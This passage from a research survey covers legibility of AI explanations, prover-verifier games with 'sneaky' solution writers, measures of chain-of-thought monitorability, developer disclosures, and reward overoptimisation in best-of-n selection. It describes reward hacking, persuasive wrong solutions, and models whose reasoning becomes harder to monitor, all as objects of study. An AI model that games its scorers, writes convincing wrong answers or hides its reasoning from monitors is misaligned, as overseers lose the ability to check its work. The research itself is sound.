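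The tax may come partly from the set-up, in which the generator had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Training it to explain readably therefore also affected how it worked out the answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the two tasks, with one model solving the problem in whatever way works best and another rewriting the solution so that a person can check it.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a *solver* purely for correctness and then leave it fixed. A *translator* reads the solver's output and writes a new solution. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it is given the true answer and must write a convincing solution that reaches a different one. They train a verifier on solutions from both roles, much as before.

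Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness, requiring only that the verifier accept correct answers, whereas Kirchner and colleagues require every answer to be correct. A generator can then make mistakes on some problems and still be checkable, which is closer to how people would use one.

The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, all small and fairly old open-weight models. On 1,024 test problems from an enlarged GSM8K, accuracy was as follows:

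| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the two accuracies, 57.0% and 56.9%, were almost guaranteed to be close. A translator that copied the final answer would match the solver's accuracy whatever explanation it gave. The system avoids a loss of accuracy by design, but whether the translations are easier to check remains open. Kim and Lee ran no human study. They observe that the translations became shorter and more structured over two rounds, and describe the improvement in legibility as qualitative.

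The 22.3% figure probably overstates the tax. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the original game did not let the model reason before writing its solution, which may have greatly reduced its accuracy. The results in this row do point in the same direction as the earlier result, on different models, but no people judged the solutions.

When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, the faithful translator must write a solution for a wrong answer. Its reward is meant to discourage it from doing this convincingly, but always penalises an unconvincing solution more. A translation with an above-average verifier score loses as many points as its standardised score, which can't exceed about 1.7 with only four translations per problem, while a below-average one loses 2 points. Kim and Lee note in their proof that in such cases both roles are trying to get an incorrect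 answer accepted, which leaves the verifier, or the human reader, as the only protection.

A reranker can use the same separation without any training. It could first settle on an answer, such as the one most candidates give or the one the verifier scores highest, and then pick the clearest candidate with that answer, so that choosing for clarity would not change the answer. This approach would share the translator's weakness, since a clear explanation of a wrong answer may be worse for the reader than a muddled one.

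### Later tests with human checkers

When people check answers, completeness can rise while soundness falls. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged answers to maths and reading questions, some of which had coloured highlights linking facts in the question to the places in the answer that used them. With highlights, students took nearly 25% less time and recognised 84% of correct answers, up from 79%. But they recognised only 55% of incorrect answers, which was worse than without highlights and little better than chance. The highlights would have looked like a success if the study had measured only speed, or only overall accuracy on a set of mostly correct answers.

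Layout has similar effects. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 participants GPT-5 solutions in six formats. Every original solution reached the right answer, and the researchers planted a single error in some. The table covers three of the formats.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | Saw an error in a correct solution | Located the planted error |
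|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

Participants also most often said that the series of subproblems made errors easiest to locate, yet that format had the highest rate of false alarms. This agrees with Balepur and colleagues' findings on preferences for plans. However, each participant checked only one problem in each format, so each format had at most 50 judgements, split between correct and faulty solutions. The gap between 7.7% and 20.8% could be due to about three people. The mix of tasks also differed between formats, because in one of the three sets of questions only two formats ever contained errors.

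A person can judge a solution through a series of small checks instead of all at once. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this approach when the person accepts a claim only if every check passes. For example, a conference organiser can test whether a schedule has conflicts by checking randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. If at least one of the J requirements fails, each check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing the conflict, however persuasive the model is.

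People also make mistakes, which limits how many checks are worth making. Suppose a false claim passes each correctly performed check half the time, and the person makes a mistake on 5% of checks. A false claim then passes a check at most 55% of the time, and a true one at least 95% of the time.

| Checks required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 95% |
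| 5 | 5% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 60% |

More checks improve soundness but reduce completeness. Smaller checks help if they make the person reliable enough at each one to offset the larger number of checks. The guarantee holds against any generator, which is much stronger than holding against a few trained attacks, but it requires known limits on both kinds of error, and nobody can supply those for most explanations. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with a second language model in place of the human, so they did not measure how reliable real people would be.

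The 45-second test also lacked a comparison with people who saw only the final answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, made that comparison with 19 undergraduates and 40 competition maths problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly with no explanation and 80.9% with one. That is a difference of only four judgements out of 152 in each condition, too few to show that explanations did harm. But these students, who had passed a maths placement test, evidently got little from them. Some contractors in the 45-second test may also have solved the school maths problems in their heads and ignored the solutions.

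Zhu and colleagues propose a score that allows for this. They sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is correct and whether a rater judges it correctly without the explanation. They measure how often raters who see the explanation are right in each group, and average the four figures. A rater who accepts every answer gets 100% in the two groups of correct answers and 0% in the other two, and so scores 0.5 even if nine in ten answers are correct.

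Most of the results use language models as raters, which agreed moderately with the students. By this measure, training a model on human preferences improved its answers without making its errors easier to detect. For one model, Tulu 3.1 8B, this training lowered the raters' success on the hardest incorrect GSM8K answers from 72% to 60%. Rewriting explanations in simpler language lowered the score by 0.06 to 0.08 for all three models tested on GSM8K.

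A different kind of rewriting did raise the score, using the candidates that a reranker would throw away. A model compares the chosen solution with several alternative solutions to the same problem, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the explanation to mark those points as uncertain. The score rose by 0.03 to 0.08 on GSM8K and by 0.02 to 0.06 on harder maths problems, mostly because raters caught more incorrect answers. On factual questions the method gave no consistent gain, and raters improved only when a stronger model had checked each claim and flagged the doubtful ones.

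## Testing whether other models can follow a chain of reasoning

A verifier judges whether a solution is correct. A separate test is whether another model can follow the reasoning behind it. Many current language models write out intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace* or *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read these traces, often with the help of other models, to catch mistakes and signs of bad intentions. This works only if readers other than the model that wrote the traces can understand them, and researchers have recently proposed three scores to measure that.

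| | Rubric grade | Transfer utility | Agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The question and a whole trace that led to a correct answer | The question and the opening of a trace that led to a correct answer | The question and the opening of any trace |
| Procedure | A strong model grades the trace against written criteria | Weak models continue the reasoning and answer | Several models of similar size continue the reasoning and answer |
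| Output | Two grades from 0 to 4 | How often they reach the correct answer | How often they reach the generator's own answer |
| Use so far | Measuring | Measuring | Training |

The rubric grader is a critic, and the models that continue a trace are listener models. None of the three studies used its score to rerank candidates.

### Grading on a rubric

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt that has a language model give each reasoning trace two grades. *Legibility* is whether the person who asked the question could read and follow the trace without help. A trace gets 4 for legibility if it is easy to follow throughout, 2 if some parts make no sense, and 0 if it is gibberish or in a different language from the question. *Coverage* is whether the trace contains every step the person would need to reach the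 answer.

The prompt includes examples based on a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. The trace "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't show where the 25 came from. A complete explanation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. Another trace reaches the right answer, then rejects it in favour of an invented "Newton's law of triangles". It still gets 4 on both, provided the final answer is 5. This scoring makes sense for monitoring, where the necessary reasoning only has to be visible somewhere, but the trace would confuse a reader if a reranker chose it.

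To check the grader, Emmons and colleagues deliberately damaged good traces. When they encoded the text, replaced words with nonsense or rewrote it in a fictional language, legibility fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. When they deleted steps, coverage fell but legibility often stayed high. They then graded traces from five models on hard science, maths and puzzle questions, counting only the questions each model had answered correctly. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main grader and repeated the grading with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

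| Model | Legibility | Coverage | Legibility, graded by Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% | 93.6% |

Scores this high are encouraging for monitoring but give a reranker little basis for choosing between traces. An average of 99.8% means that fewer than one trace in 100 lost a point. If a reranker sampled ten such traces for one question, all ten would get full marks more than 90% of the time, and it would need another way to select one. Even at Qwen3's average of 97.3%, the grade would usually rule out one or two traces at most and leave the rest tied.

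The damaged traces show that the grader can tell ordinary text from nonsense, but candidates for the same request rarely differ that much. A less capable grader may separate them better. Flash's grades ranked the five models in the same order as Pro's but were further apart, perhaps because Flash had more trouble following the worse traces. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's ability affects which missing steps it notices, so a strong grader may fill in a step that a reader could not. They intend the grades as an early warning that a new model's reasoning has become less readable, and they advise developers not to train on the grades.

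### Finishing another model's reasoning

A more demanding test is to hide the end of a trace and see whether another model can complete it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, did this with traces from 12 open-weight models:

1. Take a trace that led to a correct answer and cut it after three sentences, after six, and so on to the end.
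2. Give a weak model the problem and one of these openings, and let it continue to an answer.
3. Average the weak model's accuracy from the shortest opening to the full trace.

They call this average *first-order transfer utility*. A trace scores highly if it helps early as well as at the end. The study used competition maths (MATH), graduate science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from law school admission tests (LSAT). The weak models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and each could solve only about a fifth of the maths problems unaided.

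The table gives the maths results for seven of the models. The last column leaves out any opening that already states the answer.

| Generator | Its accuracy | Average length in tokens | Transfer utility | Without stated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 60% | 43% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 58% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 55% | 51% |
| QwQ-32B | 40% | 1,311 | 53% | 55% |
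| Gemma-3-27B | 84% | 610 | 40% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 35% | 30% |
| Magistral-Small | 85% | 684 | 34% | 35% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first of the 12 models to sixth when stated answers no longer counted, which means that much of its lead came from weak models copying the answer. OpenReasoning-32B kept its score and moved into first place. Any continuation test used for reranking would need the same correction, or the reranker could choose a trace just because its first line states the answer.

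The paper reports that more accurate generators tend to write less helpful traces, with a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the correlation pools all three question sets, and the models were most accurate on MATH, where transfer utility was lowest, and least accurate on GPQA, where it was highest. Calculated separately for each set from the paper's figures, the rank correlations are only about −0.25 for MATH, −0.13 for GPQA and −0.06 for LSAT, none of which is distinguishable from zero with 12 models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model and its traces were among the least helpful, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were also among the four most accurate overall and ranked first and third for transfer utility.

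Scores are tied much more firmly to trace length, with a correlation of 0.68 for the pooled data, 0.83 for MATH, 0.83 for GPQA and 0.69 for LSAT. Longer traces probably help because they spell out more steps, but the method also favours them directly, since a tenth of a long trace contains more text than a tenth of a short one. After Roytburg and colleagues statistically removed the effect of length, the adjusted scores still correlated with the originals at 0.73. However, the correlation was only 0.41 for MATH and 0.44 for GPQA, so the ranking on those questions depends heavily on length.

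They also devised a *second-order* score to account for traces that reveal everything at once. They recorded how far into each trace the weak model first answered correctly, and the score is higher when these points are spread evenly. In practice, the score mostly rewards short traces, and its correlation with length is −0.91.

A trace that helps a weak model finish a problem may also be easier for that model to check. In a further test, Phi-3-Mini read whole maths traces, some with an error planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and judged whether the reasoning was correct. It judged traces more accurately when they came from generators with higher transfer utility (correlation 0.85). The relationship was reversed for Llama-3.2-1B, but that model did worse than chance at finding the planted errors. On the science questions, where a listener needs to know the facts to check even a well-written trace,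 Phi-3-Mini was barely better than chance, and transfer utility didn't predict its success once length was taken into account.

Existing critics don't seem to capture transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues scored the same traces with three *reward models*, which developers use to rate answers during training. Among correct answers, the ratings barely correlated with transfer utility. A developer who reranks with a standard reward model should therefore not expect it to favour traces that other models can continue.

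### Rewarding agreement between listeners

Measuring transfer utility requires the correct answer, which a reranker doesn't have for a new request. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid needing the correct answer by checking only whether listeners reach the same answer as the generator. They call their training method REMUL and describe it in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*.

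The generator writes a trace and an answer. REMUL cuts the trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gives each opening to three listener models: Qwen3-14B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning. Each listener continues to an answer without seeing the generator's. The reward is the number of matches:

r = Σ (over listeners) Σ (over cuts) [listener's answer = generator's answer]

With three listeners and three cuts, r ranges from 0 to 9. Training makes the traces with higher rewards more probable. Because a wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one if the listeners agree with it, this reward alone lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by an average of 3.2 points. Adding a reward for correctness to the same sum also worked poorly because the two rewards interfered with each other. REMUL therefore trains for agreement first and then separately on correct final answers, leaving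 the reasoning text out of that second stage.

The main aim was *faithfulness*, meaning that a trace reflects what actually led to the answer. In one test, the researchers added a hint such as "I think the answer is Option A". When the hint changed the model's answer, they counted how often the trace mentioned the hint. They used the same measure to test whether REMUL needs several listeners and whether they need to differ from one another. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning questions, and ZebraLogicBench is a set of logic puzzles.

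| Training of Qwen3-14B | BBEH accuracy | BBEH hints mentioned | Zebra accuracy | Zebra hints mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 56.7% | 32.6% | 67.3% |
| Three different listeners | 33.3% | 59.3% | 35.7% | 70.1% |
| Three copies of the generator | 33.6% | 57.3% | 35.4% | 68.0% |
| One listener, picked at random | 29.2% | 56.1% | 32.0% | 68.5% |

Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that REMUL needs several listeners of different kinds. Their evidence for using several is stronger than their evidence for making them different. On the logic puzzles, three listeners beat one by 3.7 points of accuracy over 3,259 questions, which is unlikely to be chance unless results vary a lot between training runs. Different listeners beat copies of the same listener only on hints, by about 2 points. On BBEH the hint changed only about 60 answers, so 2 points is about one answer, and even on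 the puzzles the gap could be chance. Still, different listeners would be expected to do better if copies share each other's mistakes, as the navigation agents in the study by Zhao and colleagues seemed to.

The researchers also graded the traces for legibility, using GPT-OSS 20B and the rubric from Emmons and colleagues. The average score over four sets of questions was 93.2% before training, 94.1% after REMUL, 94.7% after training for agreement alone and 91.1% after training for correctness alone. REMUL's gain of 0.9 percentage points is about one extra point on the rubric's 0 to 4 scale for every 28 traces. On one set, FOLIO, the score fell from 93.1% to 92.8%. The ablations didn't cover legibility, so we can't tell from them whether different listeners make traces more readable.

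REMUL's traces were generally a little shorter than the original model's and changed direction less often. So a model can learn to write traces that listeners follow more consistently without making them longer, even though longer traces had higher transfer utility.

### Where the rubric and the listeners disagree

Both measuring studies include GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B scores slightly better on the legibility rubric, partly because DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switches to Chinese. Yet weak models solve far more maths problems with help from DeepSeek-R1's traces than from GPT-OSS-120B's. The comparison is loose because the two studies used mostly different questions, but an invented example shows how the two measures can rank models differently.

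One pipe fills a tank in 3 hours and another fills it in 6. How long do they take together? Two traces both end with the right answer, 2 hours.

**Trace A**
1. We want to know how long the tank takes to fill with both pipes open.
2. Two pipes are faster than one, so it must take less than 3 hours.
3. We should be careful not to simply average the two times.
4. Working this out gives 2 hours.

In Trace B, P1 fills 1/3 of the tank per hour and P2 fills 1/6. Together they fill 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 of the tank per hour, so filling the whole tank takes 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2 hours.

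Suppose three listeners each see the first line, the first two lines and the first three lines of a trace, and only one of them can solve the problem unaided. Trace A doesn't help the other two, so it gets three matches out of nine. Trace B gives those two the rates in its first line and the sum in its second.

| | Legibility | Coverage | Matches after 1, 2 and 3 lines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
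| Trace A | **4** | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 of 9 |
| Trace B | 3 | **4** | 2, 3, 3 | **8 of 9** |

A reranker that used only the legibility grade would show trace A, and one that used the listeners would show trace B. Trace B also has the higher coverage grade, so leaving coverage out would remove the more useful half of the rubric here. A person who wanted to check the answer would probably need trace B, though trace A is more pleasant to read.

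Small changes would remove the listeners' advantage. If trace A opened with "The answer is 2 hours", it would probably get nine matches even if its explanation were no better. If all three listeners could solve the problem unaided, both traces would get nine matches. The listeners, like a verifier, therefore have to be weak enough to need a clear trace but strong enough to use it.

When candidates give different answers, the agreement score partly measures how popular each answer is, because listeners will more often match the answer they would have reached anyway. Settling on the answer first, as with a verifier, would avoid this. Testing with listeners would also take considerable compute, since ten candidates with three cuts and three listeners require 90 continuations for one request.

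### What this shows about human readers

None of these studies tested whether people could follow the traces. Emmons and colleagues wrote test cases for one chemistry problem, decided what scores they deserved, and revised the prompt until the grader's scores matched. This shows that the grader applies the rubric as its designers intended, but the study didn't compare its scores with those of a panel of readers. Roytburg and colleagues had two people count changes of direction in 60 traces to check a separate measure, and they list the lack of human evaluation of legibility as a limitation. Sivakumaran and colleagues report no test on people.

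The closest human evidence comes from Kirchner and colleagues, who found that training against a small verifier kept solutions checkable for people, but their readers saw finished solutions and did not have to continue them. People may also find traces harder to use than listener models do. OpenReasoning-32B's traces averaged 5,716 tokens across the three sets of questions, which is roughly 4,000 words, or about a quarter of an hour of reading. A weak model can process all of that, while a person may give up on the first page. A model may also be able to continue a trace in a language the human reader doesn't know. So a high transfer utility suggests that the necessary steps are present, but not that a person would find them in the time available.

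### What developers disclose

In November 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed that developers publish legibility scores tied to human judgements. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) ask developers to calibrate a language model against human ratings, use it to grade reasoning traces from 0 to 4, and publish the average grade. The traces would come from tasks that the model being graded had solved, and developers would report results for different types of task. The July version of the proposal would have measured only the share of the trace in human language. The new measure is stricter, because a trace can consist entirely of ordinary words and still be impossible to follow.

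The proposal is one of five disclosures meant to show whether people can still monitor models by reading their reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has reported that its GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor this way than earlier models and can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. A legibility grade could miss this shift away from written reasoning, since a short trace may be perfectly readable but leave out most of the model's reasoning.

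Davies and Bearman also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose, and rated all three "partial" on legibility. Each publishes some evidence, but they define and measure legibility differently, so readers can't compare their results. Google DeepMind's reporting comes closest to the proposed score. The company describes the reasoning of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as legible, though harder to monitor than past models' reasoning. In a report on agents that had misbehaved, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the agents' original reasoning, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that readers would have struggled with the original.

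The proposal lets developers choose how to calibrate the grader and doesn't say how closely its ratings have to match people's. A grader could match people's average rating for a whole model and still fail to predict which of two traces for the same problem people would find clearer. For reranking, the human ratings used for calibration would be more useful than the published average, provided people had rated several traces for each problem.

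## How selecting too hard on the listener's score fails

A larger pool of candidates contains more good answers, but also more answers that the listener model overrates. *Overoptimisation* means selecting or training so hard on a score that the score keeps rising while the human outcome stalls or falls. A simple model of selection explains why the gains slow down, but the human outcome falls only if the listener's scores contain a particular kind of error.

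### A model in which more candidates never hurt

Take many candidates for one request. Give each a listener score and a human outcome, such as the share of readers who understand it, and express both in standard deviations from the average for that request. Suppose the two are jointly normal, with correlation r. This r is a *within-prompt* correlation, because it compares only answers to the same request. A candidate with score s then has an expected human outcome of r · s. If m(n) is the average of the highest of n standard normal draws, the winner's score averages m(n), and so

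expected human gain = r · m(n)

| Candidates (n) | Winner's score, m(n) | Human gain at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

If comprehension varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, choosing from 4 candidates adds about 3 points. Choosing from 100 adds about 7.5 points but takes 25 times as much computation.

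At n = 100, the winner's score is 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its human outcome is only 0.75 above. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. In the normal model, though, an overestimate does no harm by itself. As long as r is above zero, a higher score means a better expected outcome, so a larger pool always improves the winner's expected outcome at least a little.

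### Errors that do cause damage

A score can be treated as the candidate's true quality plus an error. When both are normally distributed, a very high score usually reflects both high quality and a large error in the candidate's favor. But errors can be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, the most likely reason is that one of them is extreme. If only the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score almost certainly comes from an extreme error, so the winner from a large enough pool is hardly better than a candidate picked at random.

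A rare, large error has much the same effect. In this invented example, r is 0.3 for ordinary candidates, but one candidate in 1,000 contains some quirk of wording that makes the listener score it above all the others. The human gains, in standard deviations, depend on how good the quirky candidates are:

| Candidates (n) | No quirk | Quirky candidates are average | Quirky candidates are 2 below average |
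|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.36 | −0.91 |

The quirk would barely show up in a test with ten candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the pool contains a quirky one 63% of the time. In the last column, readers would be better off with no selection.

Selecting too hard can also do harm when higher listener scores go with better human understanding for most candidates but with worse understanding among the highest-scoring ones. For instance, a listener model might score an explanation higher for every detail it adds. More detail also helps human readers until the explanation is so long that they give up, and the highest-scoring candidates are past that point.

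Khalaf and colleagues built an artificial case of this kind from 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the score equal to the true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where quality fell as the score rose. Even when the reversal covered only the top 5%, ordinary best-of-n did noticeably worse than a gentler selection rule from about n = 50. Small pools are less affected because they usually contain no response from the top 5%. Four candidates include one only 19% of the time, compared with 92% for 50 candidates.

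They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall inevitable, which is too strong, since their theorem also allows steady improvement. But the limit of one turning point is useful, because a developer who can measure the human outcome at several values of n doesn't have to worry about a second, higher peak at a larger n.

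### How far selection moves the answers

Best-of-n has a built-in limit that training lacks. It can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under the generator. The usual measure of the overall change is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is the average, over the answers that selection shows, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made them. For best-of-n it is at most

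log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.62 for n = 100. The formula comes from ranks. If a candidate scores higher than a fraction u of everything the generator writes, selection makes it n · u^(n−1) times as likely to appear, and averaging the logarithm of that over the winners gives the result.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula, which many papers treat as the exact divergence, is an upper bound. The true value is lower when the generator repeats answers. If it writes the same answer every time, the divergence is zero for any n. The bound also doesn't measure whether readers benefit, since a divergence of 3.62 could reflect a move towards clearer answers or towards answers that exploit the listener.

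The best-known measurements of overoptimisation plot quality against this divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for people. They then selected answers with a small model and scored them with the large one. The large model's score followed

R = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. It climbs until d = α/2β and then declines. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using pools of up to 1,000 and then found that it also predicted results for pools of up to 60,000. They point out that normally distributed errors could not have produced the decline, so either the errors had some other distribution or something besides noise was at work.

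More training data for the scorer made the decline less severe, but they found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat selection as choosing among normal draws with the help of M comparisons between pairs of answers, and prove that no method can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the divergence, and p is the chance that an answer in the comparison data is relevant to the request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. At n = 100, the divergence term allows a gain of 2.69σ, and best-of-n with a perfect scorer would achieve nearly as much, 2.51σ.

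The data term grows slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in step with log(pM), which for best-of-n means that ten times as much data justifies roughly ten times as many candidates. The rule can't give the right n, because nobody knows p for a real listener. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, though a 70-billion-parameter reward model again stood in for people. With a fixed amount of data, the theory predicts that the gain levels off as n grows but, like the simpler normal model, it doesn't predict a decline.

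### Falls in accuracy, and what reduces them

The clearest recent evidence of damage comes from reasoning questions, because correctness is easier to measure than understanding. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and used a reward model to choose among them. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose and then fell on all three sets of questions: GSM8K, the harder problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

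In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The chosen answer correctly calculated David's amount as 100 pounds, but then halved that instead of Sarah's amount to get Raymond's. It was wordy, set out its steps in order, and had the highest reward model score of 1,000 answers.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, which they call *caution*, lowers the scores of untypical answers. They train a small network on ordinary answers from the generator to predict the reward model's internal response to a text. The prediction is accurate for familiar kinds of text and poor for unfamiliar ones, so they subtract its error from the score:

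adjusted score = score − c · (prediction error)

where c sets the size of the penalty. The laundry answer dropped from 1st to 996th. The table gives accuracy for the reward model alone, for the adjusted score, and for a rule that ignores the reward model and picks the most typical answer.

| Questions | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Adjusted score, n = 512 | Most typical answer, n = 512 |
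|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the fall on GSM8K, the set the small network was trained on. On the other two sets, leaving out the reward model worked better than correcting it, so by n = 512 its scores were making the selection worse. Some of the improvement may come from formatting, since the penalty also favours answers that follow the required layout.

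The speaker weight λ is similar to caution, but it discourages text the generator would rarely write rather than text unfamiliar to the scorer. Both could reject something a reader needs. For example, if a generator nearly always explains the basketball problem with season totals, the per-game plan is unusual, and a strong enough penalty would reject it even though people found it easier to follow.

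Khalaf and colleagues keep the scores unchanged but select less strictly. In *soft best-of-n*, the chance of showing candidate i is proportional to exp(t · score of i), so t works like α in the RSA speaker's rule. With t = 1 and two candidates, the one that scores a point higher is shown 73% of the time. They also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws the number of candidates at random around a chosen average and comes very close to the best possible trade-off between score and divergence.

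Each method has a setting to tune, and their algorithm HedgeTune searches for the value at which true quality peaks. It needs a sample of answers with both a listener's score and a true score, which for legibility means results from human readers. In their tests with trained reward models, where a larger reward model again supplied the true scores, tuning kept quality at its peak in the runs where it would otherwise have fallen. In runs where the small reward model's scores conflicted with the true scores throughout, the best setting was no selection.

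### Agreeing overall and choosing badly

The gain from selection depends on the within-prompt correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores, but developers often check the correlation across all answers to all prompts, which can be very different. For example, a judge that gives every answer to an easy question 90 and every answer to a hard one 50 may agree well with the true scores overall, but its scores can't be used to choose between two answers to the same question because they are always equal.

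Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 picked the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its choices achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, which Landesberg calls *recovery*. The reference scores came with the dataset, and the paper doesn't establish that people gave them, so these results measure agreement with stored labels that may not match readers' judgments.

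The normal model makes a prediction about recovery. A perfect scorer gains m(n) and an imperfect one gains r · m(n), so recovery should equal r for any size of pool. Landesberg's comparison of five judges on 500 of the prompts lets us check this:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
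| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

All five are within 6 points of the prediction. The model evidently works well here for pools of four, which rarely contain extreme scores, but these results can't show what would happen with pools of 100. The model doesn't fit another dataset, RewardBench2, where the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 and the recovery was 87%.

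Easy comparisons make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%. But GPT-5 was no better at telling the similar answers apart.

Ties were part of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. When the scores differed, it rated the better answer higher in 68% of cases. Counting ties as coin flips lowers that to 55%. Any coarse scale can produce ties, including the legibility rubric for reasoning traces. A listener's probabilities will rarely tie exactly, but if the listener is overconfident, the differences between them can be too small to trust.

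Asking the judge to compare answers directly helps when there are two candidates. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 tied 60% of the time when it scored each answer separately and 4% when it compared them, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. But the advantage disappeared when Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four candidates. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26% with separate scores and 12% with comparisons, which also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's recovery was also lower with comparisons, at 69%, than with separate scores, at 80%. That test had only 40 prompts, and the 80% is so far above GPT-5's usual 21% that the figures deserve little weight.

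Averaging repeated scores is another way to break ties. At least two answers tied for GPT-5's highest score on 99% of 500 prompts. Averaging five scores per answer reduced this to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48% to 51%. For most ties, the averaged scores evidently contained little information about which answer was better.

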